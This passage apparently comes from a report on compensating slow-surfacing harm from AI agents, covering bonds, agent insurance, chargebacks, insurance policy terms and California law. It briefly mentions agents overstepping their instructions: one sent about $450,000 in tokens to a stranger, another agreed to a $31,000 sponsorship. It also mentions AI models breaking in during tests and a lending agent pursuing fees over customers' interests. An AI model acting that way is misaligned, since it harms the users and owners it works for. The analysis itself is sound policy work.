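
### Repairing first and paying for what remains

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, describe a system called Recourse that tries to undo the damage before it pays anyone. It covers an action only if a contract specifies the following in advance:

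- what the agent may touch
- how to reverse a mistake
- which losses count
- a formula for the payout
- the evidence that the formula needs
- the deadlines.

The firm's bond must also cover the most it could owe under the contract.

For example, a firm might let an agent delete rows from one part of a database. The contract names a backup, caps the payout at $1,000 and requires a $10,000 bond. If the agent deletes too much, Recourse restores the backup and then pays for the downtime and any rows still missing.

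Recourse does not cover harm that nobody can reverse or cap beforehand, including leaked data, irreversible transfers and losses that spread without limit. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes a real case in which an agent sent crypto tokens worth about $450,000 to a stranger who had asked for about $320. Recourse would exclude this transfer. A deposit behind a promised payment cap could pay out, but only the sum fixed in advance.

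For an automatic payout, Recourse also requires evidence that is either signed by an outside company, such as the database host, or open to anyone to check. If the evidence is backed only by the firm's own software, the claim goes to arbitration. All the evidence in the trials with a database, a code repository and a simulated cloud service was of this weaker kind.

A claimant who seeks an automatic payout posts a bond, b. Anyone can then challenge the claim for a limited time by posting a bond of γ × b, and the loser forfeits theirs. If inspecting the claim costs c and the chance that it is false is p, a challenger breaks even when:

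p = (γ + c/b) / (1 + γ)

If each side posts a $100 bond and an inspection costs $10, a challenge is worthwhile only if the claim is at least 55% likely to be false. Cutting the challenger's bond to $50 lowers this threshold to 40% but makes frivolous challenges cheaper. Both thresholds apply to a challenger who goes ahead whatever the inspection shows. For someone who can learn the truth by inspecting and would challenge only false claims, the threshold is just 10%. In a simulation with exaggerated claims and nobody to challenge them, losses were about five times as high as normal.

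In tests with a simulated database, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by 49.8% (±12.6 percentage points) compared with a system that only checks permissions and undoes what it can. In one set of runs, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. More than half of that reduction, 1,332 units, was harm that Recourse's eligibility test prevented by blocking some actions. Recourse paid compensation for the other 1,198 units. An ordinary escrow company using the same payout rule achieved exactly the same reduction.

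Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that an uncontested claim could cost $278 in network fees, or 28% of a $1,000 payout. But they assumed fees thousands of times higher than those in the live tests of verifiable agent insurance on the same network. At the fees in those tests, the claim would cost a few cents.

### An insurer that can read the logs

Hu and Chen (2025), in *Insured Agents*, propose that an insurer post the deposit on the agent's behalf. In return, the insurer receives a premium and access to the agent's private logs, which lets it monitor the agent without making the logs public. If the insurer rejects a valid claim, the customer can take it to an outside verifier, and the loser forfeits a bond and pays the verifier's fee.

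The proposal includes a proof that agents will behave honestly under certain conditions. One is that the agent's own deposit, plus the value of its future business, exceeds what it could gain by cheating. But the proof assumes that customers see their losses and that the verifier never makes a mistake.

Late discovery makes the condition much harder to meet. A lending firm that plans to close has no future business to lose, so its own deposit would have to exceed its $10 million gain. With a 50% chance of discovery, the deposit would have to exceed $20 million. If the firm also values a dollar lost in year five at 61 cents today, as in the earlier calculations, the required deposit rises to about $33 million.

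Access to the logs gives the insurer mixed incentives too. If the insurer finds a flaw in year one, it has good reason to make the firm fix the agent, because that prevents future claims. But it has a financial reason not to tell customers whom the agent has already harmed, since they could then claim against it.

### A claim in year five

Suppose one of these systems covered the lending firm, and a customer discovered in year five that her loan never suited her. Under the Agentic Risk Standard, the loan would have passed its evaluation in year one, and the job would have closed after settlement. The parties can set their own deadlines, so they could postpone the evaluation for five years, but the agent's fee and collateral would stay locked up until then.

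Verifiable agent insurance normally allows claims for 30 days after a session with the agent ends. If the firm retires its promise before the session ends, claims close 30 days after the retirement. The firm can then withdraw its deposit, provided no claim is open. If harms take a median of five years to surface, a customer whose harm surfaced at the median would be almost five years too late to claim, and the 30-day window would catch only about 1% of the harms that eventually surface.

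Recourse contracts set their own deadlines, but repair becomes harder with time. Yesterday's backup can restore a deleted table, but restoring a five-year-old backup, if it still exists, could erase five years of newer entries. Overpaid interest is easier to refund, because a formula can calculate the amount at any time. If the overcharged customer also lost her home, Recourse would probably not cover that loss, because nobody could have capped it in advance.

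A blockchain can pay a customer even if the firm refuses to cooperate, and its record of past claims survives if the firm closes. These advantages may matter much more for harm that surfaces after five years than for harm that surfaces in the first month. However, in both verifiable agent insurance and Recourse, the firm itself stores the full evidence.

### How card networks handle late disputes

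Card payments have had a similar system for decades. In a chargeback, the customer's bank reverses a payment and recovers the money from the merchant's bank, which then charges the merchant. *Dispute timeframes*, a guide from the payment company Adyen, gives the usual time limit for disputing a payment as 120 days from when the customer expects to receive the product. For some purchases made well in advance, such as travel, Visa and Mastercard allow up to 540 days from the transaction.

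Under Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language* (2021), if a merchant goes bankrupt before delivering, the customer's bank has 120 days from the last expected delivery date to start a dispute, but no more than 540 days from the payment. The merchant's bank normally bears the loss if the merchant cannot pay, so it has reason to check which merchants it accepts. It may also hold back part of a risky merchant's sales as a reserve, often 5–10% for about six months. Holding 10% of the lending firm's $10 million in annual fees for six months would keep about $500,000 in reserve at any time.

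Chargebacks can work even after a merchant has closed, because a solvent bank covers the refund. But a 540-day limit on disputes would cover only about 19% of harms if the median lag were five years, compared with 64% if it were one year. Customers can also dispute only certain problems, such as goods that never arrived or that the merchant misdescribed. Someone who received exactly the loan she signed for might have no grounds for a dispute.

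Long dispute deadlines also affect businesses that have delivered what they sold. If a grocer sells a gift card for a spa and the spa goes bankrupt, the grocer could face a dispute even though it delivered the card. In October 2021 Visa shortened the deadline for gift cards with no expiry date to 120 days from the purchase. In Visa's example, a customer buys a card on 1 November, learns of the bankruptcy on 20 February, and has until 1 March to start a dispute. Companies that supply part of an AI agent would probably ask for similar limits.

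New payment protocols for agents add little protection. According to *Quantifying Trust*, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent create signed proof of what a customer authorised, while x402 carries out payments. None of the three protocols provides escrow or reimbursement, so customers would have to rely on the dispute rights of the card or account they used. Signed proof helps a customer whose agent spent money without permission, but it could hurt a customer who gave her agent broad permission to find a loan, because it shows that she agreed.

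### What a seven-year window would need

Under the earlier assumptions, about seven years was the best holding period for harms with a five-year median lag. To keep claims open that long, an independent archive would have to store the logs. Hashes on a blockchain can show that a log is genuine, but they can't recreate a missing one. If the lending firm dissolved in year three without such an archive, verifiable agent insurance would treat every missing log as a breach. Customers with sound loans would then win their claims too, and the deposit would go to whoever filed first.

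Locking up enough money would be much more expensive. Suppose the firm serves 20,000 new customers a year, each of whom could lose $1,500. With a 30-day window, about 1,600 loans are open to claims at any time, and covering them all takes a deposit of about $2.5 million. With a seven-year window, 140,000 loans are open and the deposit is $210 million. At 8% a year, the cost of tying up the money rises from about $200,000 to $16.8 million, which is more than the firm's annual fees.

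The prototypes set aside much less money because they are designed for few claims at once. Verifiable agent insurance requires only enough for a single payout. In the Recourse tests, a bond worth ten maximum payouts covered bursts of eight failures but not sixteen. A flaw shared by every loan could bring thousands of claims at once.

A guarantor could reduce this cost, but it would have to stay solvent for seven years after it sold the cover. If it charged too little, it might not find out until it had sold several more years of underpriced cover. The deposit's currency also matters over that period. Verifiable agent insurance holds deposits and sets payouts in ether, a cryptocurrency whose dollar value could easily halve or double in seven years. Recourse uses a digital token pegged to the dollar.

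The guarantor would also have to watch for false claims by the firm. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* acknowledges that a firm could deliberately trigger breaches in its own sessions and drain the deposit before real customers file. A lending firm that found a flaw in year two could do this before its customers suspected anything.

A longer window helps only if someone finds the harm before the window closes. Challengers in Recourse earn money by checking claims already filed, so they have no reason to search for harm that customers have missed. A reward for finding such harm could give them a reason. If reviewing the firm's loans costs $50,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw, the reward would have to exceed $500,000.

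Searching for breaches takes far less work when software can check the rule. The verifier for verifiable agent insurance took about a third of a second to check a log of 10,000 entries, so it could check 20,000 logs of that size in about two hours. If an auditor checked every new log against the firm's promises each week, customers could learn of many breaches within the existing 30 days, without anyone locking up more capital. People would still have to review the false alarms. The firm would then need a seven-year window mainly for harms that its rules don't cover, such as a loan that met every limit but did not suit the customer.

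## What insurers cover, exclude and charge for AI agents

The lending firm could not afford to set aside $210 million for seven years, but it could pay an insurer to take on part of the risk. Whether that insurance pays in year five depends on the form of the policy and on what the firm does before then.

### The same claim under two kinds of policy

Suppose a firm buys $5 million of professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O) cover, which pays for mistakes in the services a company sells. In year one the firm's AI agent puts 20,000 customers into unsuitable loans, and nobody complains until year five. An occurrence policy from year one would still pay, but a claims-made policy would pay only if the firm had renewed it every year since.

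The renewed policy covers mistakes made in year one only if its retroactive date goes back that far. A firm that stays with one insurer usually keeps its original date, but a new insurer may cover only mistakes made from the day its own policy starts.

A firm that stops renewing its policy can buy an extended reporting period, or "tail", during which customers can still claim for earlier mistakes. It normally has to decide within a month or two of the policy ending, and a tail of several years usually costs more than a year's premium. The owners of a lender that is closing have little reason to pay for one, since customers probably can't sue them personally.

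| What the firm does | Claims-made: does it pay in year five? | Occurrence: does it pay in year five? |
|---|---|---|
| Renews every year and keeps its retroactive date | Yes, under the year-five policy | Yes, under the year-one policy |
| Changes insurer in year three and gets a new retroactive date | No | Yes |
| Closes at the end of year two without a tail | No | Yes |
| Closes at the end of year two with a three-year tail | Yes | Yes |
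| Renews in year three with a new AI exclusion | No | Yes |

An occurrence policy is not always better. If the firm closed at the end of year two, its occurrence policies would not cover the customer whose low opening rate jumps in year four. A three-year tail would, because its coverage depends on when the firm made the mistake.

Selling the firm creates another gap in coverage. In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), the insurance lawyer David Halbreich describes "straddle" claims, which involve conduct both before and after a merger. The tail policy often excludes claims that involve any conduct after the merger, while the buyer's new policy may exclude claims that involve conduct before it. An agent that arranged the same kind of bad loans before and after a sale would produce a straddle claim.

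### Notice duties and limits

Claims-made policies usually require the firm to report a claim before the policy ends or shortly afterwards, and American courts tend to enforce that deadline strictly. Under an occurrence policy, most states let an insurer deny a claim for being reported late only if the delay harmed the insurer's position.

Many claims-made policies also let a firm report a problem before anyone has made a claim. If the lender found the flaw in year two and described it to its insurer in enough detail, the year-two policy would cover the claims that arrived in year five. If it renewed without reporting the flaw, the insurer could later refuse to pay because the firm had hidden a known problem. This gives the firm a reason to report a flaw it has found, but not to look for one. According to Zorz, insurers can also use what a firm wrote about its AI governance as grounds for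 denying a claim. For example, an insurer could deny a lender's claim if the lender had said that a person reviewed every loan and nobody did.

Even a valid policy may cover little of the loss. An aggregate limit caps the total an insurer pays under one policy, and legal costs often count toward it. If the lender's defence cost $1 million, $4 million of its $5 million limit would remain, or $200 for each customer who had lost $1,500. Professional liability policies also commonly exclude refunds of the policyholder's own fees, so the insurer could dispute up to $10 million of the $30 million loss.

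Occurrence and claims-made policies treat a long-running flaw differently. Suppose the agent ran for five years, customers lost $6 million each year, and each annual policy had a $5 million limit. Five occurrence policies could together pay up to $25 million. Claims-made policies usually treat claims with a common cause as a single claim, made when the first customer complained, so only one policy would pay, up to $5 million.

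### Policies that do not mention AI

The lender's professional liability cover would probably be claims-made. Its general liability policy would probably be on an occurrence basis, but such policies mainly cover bodily injury, property damage and a few other wrongs such as defamation, and the lender's customers lost only money.

Most policies leave it unclear whether they cover an AI agent's mistakes. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) calls this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" losses that insurers discovered a decade ago in policies they had not priced for hacking. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may fall under conventional policies. That figure comes from a study led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance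 for agents and would benefit if companies decided their old policies were not enough.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares two surveys. Nearly half of the Lloyd's of London underwriters in one survey thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in the other had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two groups answered different questions, so the gap is only suggestive.

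Policies that don't mention AI lead to disputes because one loss can fit several descriptions. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a false legal citation looks like professional negligence, while a poisoned data source looks like a cyber intrusion or a technology error. The lender's professional liability insurer might argue that the software had failed, while its technology insurer might argue that the lender had given bad advice. Rosanes expects similar arguments between companies. The deployer may blame the developer, which may reply that the deployer set the agent up badly or gave it too much access. After five years, resolving either kind of dispute could depend on logs that the lender has deleted.

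### Exclusions

Some insurers exclude AI. Since January 2026, they have been able to use a standard form to exclude bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The form comes from Verisk, which drafts wordings for much of the American insurance industry. It would change little for the lender's customers, because general liability insurance would not have covered their losses.

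Exclusions in professional liability matter more to them. Rosanes reports research by the insurance broker Willis showing that, between January 2025 and January 2026, insurers in that market moved from saying nothing about AI to either covering it explicitly or excluding it absolutely. With claims-made cover, a new exclusion also applies to earlier mistakes. A lender that accepts such an exclusion in year three loses its protection for loans from year one, even though it had cover when it made them.

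Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance items, made up of 14 AI products, six older types of policy and six exclusions. Three people independently judged from public descriptions whether each item covered, excluded or did not address each threat. They counted a threat as covered if an insurer's product page named it. The contracts could be narrower, so the results are an upper limit on the cover insurers openly offer.

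### Policies written for AI

The new products cover different events. AIUC, which launched in July 2025, combines a safety standard, an audit and liability insurance. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) gives the examples of a sales agent that exposes personal data and a finance assistant that misquotes tax information. Armilla, another specialist, launched liability cover backed by Lloyd's in April 2025. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, mainly against drift, in which a model gets worse as real-world data diverges from its training data.

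| Provider | What its public descriptions say it covers | Could it help the lender's customers? |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Harm caused by an agent, including wrong financial information | Possibly, since its examples include purely financial harm |
| Armilla | False output, poor performance and wider AI liability | Possibly, if an unsuitable loan counts as poor performance |
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model that performs worse than expected | Only if the agreed measure includes whether loans suit customers |
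| CFC | AI wording added to professional, technology and cyber policies | Possibly, through the professional policy |
| Coalition | Deepfakes and the response to them | No |

The choice of measure is critical for a performance product. The lending agent performed very well on fee income, the measure its owners cared about.

Leung and colleagues also include products from HSB, a Munich Re company, and from AXA XL and Testudo. Armilla and the insurer Chaucer announced a later product, Vanguard AI, in February 2026, and *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) lists it as a coordinated insurance structure. Insurers advertise all of these products but generally do not publish the contracts. A deployer worried about slow harm would have to ask each insurer for the aggregate limit, the retroactive date and the length of any tail. It should also ask whether the policy pays when customers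 have lost only money.

### After the incidents of summer 2026

The break-ins by AI models during tests led cyber insurers to review their policies. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* reported in August 2026 that these insurers included MSIG, QBE and Beazley. Most insurers were clarifying how existing terms apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE said its cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, and Beazley said it was developing new cover.

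The lender can take little reassurance from these statements. Most cyber policies require a security event, such as unauthorised access, but the lending agent used only the access its owners gave it. Claims Journal also reports that some insurers may treat a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed" as a non-cyber event, and that parts of the industry were discussing exclusions for such cases. The summer's incidents caused no reported damage, so they did not test how insurers would respond to a large claim.

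### What the loss data contain

Insurers have few AI claims to learn from. In October, Sellers (2026) reported the most detailed loss history so far, a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*. Deepfakes and copyright dominate the study, and companies that deploy AI barely appear in it.

*Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) gives a different picture, based on work by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo. It counts more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI from 2020 to 2025, with filings up 137% in the last year. It also concludes that companies using other firms' AI tools bear most of the risk. Both findings could be right, because deployers may be responsible for harms that have not yet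 led to claims. The lending firm's customers, for example, don't know they have anything to look for, whereas copyright owners can search for copies of their work.

Some deployers are beginning to face claims. *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026) reports that underwriters see rising losses as lawyers adopt AI. In a Gallagher survey, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had losses linked to AI.

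A few very large cases can also distort any average. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, according to EconoFact. If 249 other suits cost $1 million each, that settlement would make up 86% of the total cost of all 250.

### Setting a price with few claims

Insurers have few claims to go on, so they use tests. Trout and colleagues recommend using an agent's test scores to fill in for some of the missing claims history. They argue that conventional models would always be out of date, because the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. Armilla says it combines a technical evaluation with trends in lawsuits, regulation and contracts.

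Suppose an insurer tests the lending agent on 1,000 simulated customers and finds no unsuitable loans. The true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Among 20,000 real customers, that would mean 60 bad loans and $90,000 in losses. But the test might also have missed a flaw that affects every customer. If the insurer puts the chance of this at 1%, a figure nobody has good data for, it has to add $300,000 to its loss estimate, more than three times the $90,000 based on the test.

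Evidence about past losses is poor too. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li notes that agents leave a thin audit trail and may act differently when given the same task twice. The customers most eager to buy may also be the riskiest. In a survey by the Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research group, firms that used generative AI heavily or had had a serious incident tended to be more interested in cover.

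### Pricing from agents' recorded behaviour

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing each job from its trace, the record of what the agent did. The method, called trace-economic underwriting, first sorts the agent's actions into types such as reading, writing, deleting and moving money. It then scores each action by how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it happens in the job and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. An easily reversed action scores low whatever its other ratings.

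The method combines the average score with the worst scores and converts the result into a probability of a claim, p. The expected claim is:

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here S is the size of the loss, D the deductible, C the policy limit and ρ the share the customer keeps. The factor v reduces the figure when it would be hard to prove that the agent caused the loss.

For example, the expected claim is $360 on a job with a 2% chance of a $50,000 loss, a $10,000 deductible, a $25,000 limit, a v of 0.8 and a 10% share for the customer. The insurer adds a 20% margin and a charge for bad outcomes, set at 0.3 times the average claim in the worst 5% of cases. That average is $7,200, so the premium comes to $2,592. Most of the premium pays for the capital the insurer needs in case of a bad year.

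Xu and colleagues used 25,000 simulated jobs to compare this with charging everyone the same price for the same AI product. The average pricing error fell from $17,700 under the flat price to $569. The flat price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per job and subsidized some financial users by up to $55,000. In the simulation, low-risk customers then left, and the flat price rose toward the cost of insuring the riskiest customers.

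The improvement partly reflects the test's design, because the method's own rules also define the losses it is meant to predict. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not confirm the size of the losses. The risk score reached 0.637 when used to predict trouble in 5,000 real coding jobs, compared with 0.676 for a neural network, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

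The traces were more useful for preventing losses. On 1,000 real coding jobs, stopping or reviewing risky actions cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. This required reviewing 18.8% of jobs, compared with 51.3% for a panel of AI reviewers that gave the same protection.

When harm is slow to surface, the method lets an insurer raise the price as soon as it sees a risky act, without waiting five years for a claim. This works only if the method's rules recognise the act as risky. An unsuitable loan can look much like a suitable one in the log, and most of the real traces came from coding.

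### Why early losses look too low

An insurer's loss ratio is its claims divided by its premiums. Suppose an insurer triples its sales of occurrence policies for AI agents each year but charges too little, so every $1 of premium will eventually bring $1.20 in claims. Assume the claims surface with a median lag of five years and a constant chance of discovery.

| Policies sold in | Premiums | Eventual claims | Claims reported by the end of year three | Loss ratio so far |
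|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | $10 million | $12 million | $4.1 million | 41% |
| Year two | $30 million | $36 million | $8.7 million | 29% |
| Year three | $90 million | $108 million | $14.0 million | 16% |
| All years | $130 million | $156 million | $26.8 million | 21% |

The insurer will lose $26 million before expenses and investment income, although it seems to be making a large profit. Its newest policies also look the safest, because their claims have had the least time to surface. A manager could easily take this as a sign that agents are improving, and cut prices.

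Public incident counts have the same problem. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that its source, the AI Incident Database, relies on media reports and keeps updating its figures for past years. The database added 101 incidents from August to October 2025 and 148 from May to July 2026. But Atherton (2025), who writes the database's roundups, explains that some of the 2025 additions had surfaced late or waited to be processed, so the rise is a poor measure of how quickly harm is growing.

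Actuaries correct for the delay by estimating what share of claims has surfaced so far. The simplest method, the chain ladder, takes this share from older policies. If 12.9% of claims normally surface in the first year, the $14.0 million reported on the year-three policies implies a total of $108 million. The insurer should hold $94 million for claims that customers have not yet made. This estimate is unstable because an extra $1 million claim raises the projected total by $7.7 million.

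The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method is steadier. It estimates only the claims still to come, using the loss ratio the insurer expected when it set the price. With an expected ratio of 70%, the reserve would be $55 million, and an extra $1 million claim would raise the projected total by only $1 million. But the reserve would be $39 million too small because the expected ratio was too optimistic.

Both methods require an estimate of how quickly claims surface, and no AI-agent policies are old enough to provide one. An actuary might borrow the pattern from another line of insurance, where half of all claims surface within a year. The actuary would then estimate that the year-three policies will cost $28 million instead of $108 million.

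Claims-made insurers have much less to estimate, since they owe nothing for claims made after the policy and any extended reporting period end. Their early results can still mislead others. If each year's business eventually produced $12 million in claims, a claims-made insurer would pay $1.6 million in year one and $6 million in year five. Anyone who judged the risk from first-year claims would underestimate it by a factor of 7.5.

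### One flaw, many policyholders

Insurers normally rely on losses averaging out across many customers. Suppose one insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $5 million claim in a given year. It expects to pay $50,000 per firm. If the claims are independent, the average payout per firm varies from year to year with a standard deviation of about $16,000. With 10,000 firms, the standard deviation falls to about $5,000.

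Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a model used by 40% of the firms has a serious flaw that leads each of those firms to make a claim. The average payment in such a year is $2 million per firm. A formula from Xu and colleagues gives the variation that remains however many firms the insurer covers. It is the square root of q(1 − q), where q is the chance of a shared flaw, multiplied by the difference between the average payments in bad and normal years. In this example it is about $194,000, nearly four times the expected cost in a normal year.

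The 40% share is plausible, since Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Late discovery would make the problem worse. If the flaw went unnoticed for three years, insurers could owe up to $2 billion under the 1,000 firms' claims-made policies, or up to $6 billion under occurrence policies, because each year's occurrence policy has its own limit.

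Analysts at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter doubt that AI alone creates this kind of concentration. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, they argue that AI does not by itself produce the single points of failure that usually worry catastrophe modellers, although it is likely to make cyber events more frequent and severe. Firms also give the same model different instructions and limits, which may stop one flaw from harming all their customers. But the analysts were considering cyber events, and a shared tendency to chase fee income could harm customers without an outage or attack.

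CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers, modelled on the one for nuclear accidents. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI developers could also insure one another through a mutual fund, or sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens.

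In the meantime, they advise insurers to exclude shared risks that are currently uninsurable, such as losses from failures at the companies that supply the models. The lender could then be covered for setting its agent the wrong target but not for a flaw in the underlying model. Because both caused its loss, customers might wait while the insurer and the firm settle which cause counts.

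## What existing law gives a claimant who finds the harm late

If insurance pays nothing, the lending firm's customers have only their legal claims. Suppose a customer discovers in year five that the agent put her into an unsuitable loan in year one, and that the loan has cost her $1,500. She and the firm are in California. She has to choose a defendant, find a legal ground that covers a financial loss, sue before the deadline and prove her case with whatever records remain.

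### Whom she can sue

The obvious defendant is the firm that used the AI system. Employers are normally liable for what their employees do at work, but software is not an employee. Better Markets cites the Duke law professor Deborah DeMott, who argues that an AI system cannot be an "agent" in the legal sense, meaning someone who has authority to act for another and owes them duties. On that view, the system is a tool, and the firm is responsible for how it uses it.

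PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) explains that California's AB 316, in force since January, also prevents people and companies that build, adapt or use AI from defending themselves by blaming the system. The customer still has to show that the firm did something wrong.

The Air Canada chatbot case is an example of how a claimant might prove negligence. Jake Moffatt, a customer, relied on the chatbot's false statement that he could apply for a bereavement fare after buying his ticket. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded him C$650.88 plus interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

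Responsibility is less clear when an agent exceeds its instructions. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay about $31,000 for a sponsorship, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao compares an agent that drifts from its task to an employee on a "frolic", a private errand for which the employer is not liable. The more an agent drifts, the stronger the case for suing its developer instead. The lending agent did not drift, because it pursued the fee target its owners had set.

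The customer could also sue the agent provider, the company that turned the model into a lending product. PYMNTS reports that a court let job applicants bring discrimination claims directly against Workday, a software company, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it.

Holding the developer liable is harder. Herbosch explains that American law usually treats a harmful AI output as a design defect, so the claimant has to show that the developer could reasonably have made the model safer. Developers must also warn users of known dangers, but if the developer had told the lender that its model pursues targets too literally, it would have a good defense to a failure-to-warn claim.

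Even a careless developer may not have caused this loss, since a better-tested model might have chosen the same loan. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical cases. If better testing had a 40% chance of preventing the loan, the customer would recover 40% of her loss, or $600. California appellate courts have rejected that rule even in medical cases, so there she would have to show that better testing would probably have prevented the loan.

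### When the loss is only money

Courts readily award negligence damages for injury or property damage, but usually refuse when the loss is purely financial. Lawyers call this the economic loss rule. One reason is that a single careless act can cost a vast number of people money. In 2015 a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court held in 2019 that the businesses could not recover their lost income from the gas company.

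Another reason is that people with a contract can use it to agree who bears which losses. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), a homeowner alleged that he lost his house because the bank carelessly mishandled his requests to change his loans. The same court held that the bank owed him no duty of care in handling them. That ruling is a serious problem for the lending firm's customer, though its reasoning fits her case poorly, because she could hardly have bargained over a flaw that nobody knew about.

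Strict product liability has the same limit, so the claimant cannot avoid the rule by calling the model a defective product. Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents* that writing on AI liability has focused on physical harm, although only a small fraction of AI applications involve it.

The rule has exceptions. An ordinary lender does not have to find a borrower the best deal, but a mortgage broker in California must put the borrower's interests first. This firm managed its customers' borrowing, which makes it look more like a broker. A firm can also be liable for financial loss caused by its false statements, which is how Moffatt recovered his money. Consumer statutes provide further grounds for a claim.

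| Legal ground | What she must show | What she can recover | Usual deadline in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written contract | The firm broke a promise | Her loss | Four years, normally from the breach |
| Professional negligence | The firm acted as her adviser and took too little care | Her loss | Two years, usually from discovery |
| Breach of fiduciary duty | The firm owed her loyalty and put its fees first | Her loss, or the firm's profit | Four years, usually from discovery |
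| Fraud | The firm knowingly or recklessly misled her | Her loss, possibly with punitive damages | Three years from discovery |
| Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice | Only what the firm took from her | Four years, sometimes from discovery |
| Federal Truth in Lending Act | The firm misstated the cost of the loan | Her loss and a limited extra sum | One year from the violation, three for some mortgage rules |

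The Unfair Competition Law is the easiest of these to use because she would not have to prove that the firm was careless or dishonest, but she would recover much less. The firm took $10 million in fees from 20,000 customers, or $500 each. If the other $1,000 of her loss was interest paid to the investors who bought her loan, she could not recover it from the firm under this law.

Fraud may be harder to prove against a firm that uses an agent than against one that employs people. If a human loan officer knows that a loan is unsuitable, the law usually treats the employer as knowing it too. If an AI system is only a tool, its logs may record that it was breaking a rule even if no one at the firm knew. Courts have not settled whether such a record counts as the firm's knowledge.

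### What the developer's contract allows

The lender might try to pass its losses on to the developer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, in the version available in late November 2026, still cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap applies to claims for breach of contract, negligence and strict product liability. The terms also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary of the August 2026 terms by the tracker ConductAtlas, describes a similar 12-month cap.

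The lender pays $200,000 a year in fees, so its claim would normally be capped at that amount, and a late claim might recover nothing. Anthropic's clause does not specify which event the 12 months are counted back from. If it is the claim, a lender that stopped using the model in year two would have paid no fees in that period. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, from 2023, counted the 12 months back from the event that caused the liability, which would keep the cap at $200,000 however late the claim came.

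Both companies' terms make an exception for indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's costs when an outsider sues. Anthropic's indemnity covers intellectual property claims, so it would help a customer sued over copyright but not one sued by 20,000 borrowers. The terms also make the customer responsible for checking that outputs suit its purpose, including whether a person should review them. A developer could cite that clause to argue that the lender was at fault. California law bars companies from using contracts to limit their liability for fraud or deliberate harm, but nobody in this case caused harm deliberately.

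These caps do not bind the borrowers, who never agreed to them. Their main obstacle is the economic loss rule. If a court found an exception and held the developer partly responsible, a borrower could collect her whole financial loss from the developer, because California makes defendants jointly and severally liable for economic damages.

### Deadlines in California

If every deadline in the table ran from year one, all would have passed by the end of year five. The discovery rule postpones the start until the claimant suspects, or has reason to suspect, that someone's wrongdoing has harmed her. Time then runs even if she has no proof, so a claimant who waits for proof may miss the deadline.

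She also has to explain why she could not reasonably have found out sooner. If her monthly statements showed the interest rate, the firm will argue that she could have compared it with other lenders' rates in year one. She has a better answer if the firm was her adviser, because California courts expect less suspicion from someone who was entitled to trust the other party.

The limitations period for a claim against the developer does not necessarily start when the borrower discovers the lender's mistake. In *Fox v. Ethicon* (2005), a patient sued her surgeon after an operation went wrong and learned only later that a surgical stapler might have been faulty. The California Supreme Court held that she could sue the stapler's maker if she had no earlier reason to suspect the device. Similarly, a borrower might first blame a careless loan officer and learn only from the lender's documents that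 an AI model had chosen her loan.

If a firm hides its wrongdoing, the rule on fraudulent concealment stops the deadline for suing from running for as long as the concealment keeps the claimant reasonably unaware of her claim. This would apply if the lender found the flaw in year two and told customers who asked that their loans were fine. Silence alone is usually not enough unless the firm had a duty to speak, as an adviser would. The rule also does not apply if the owners never knew about the flaw, because they could not have concealed it.

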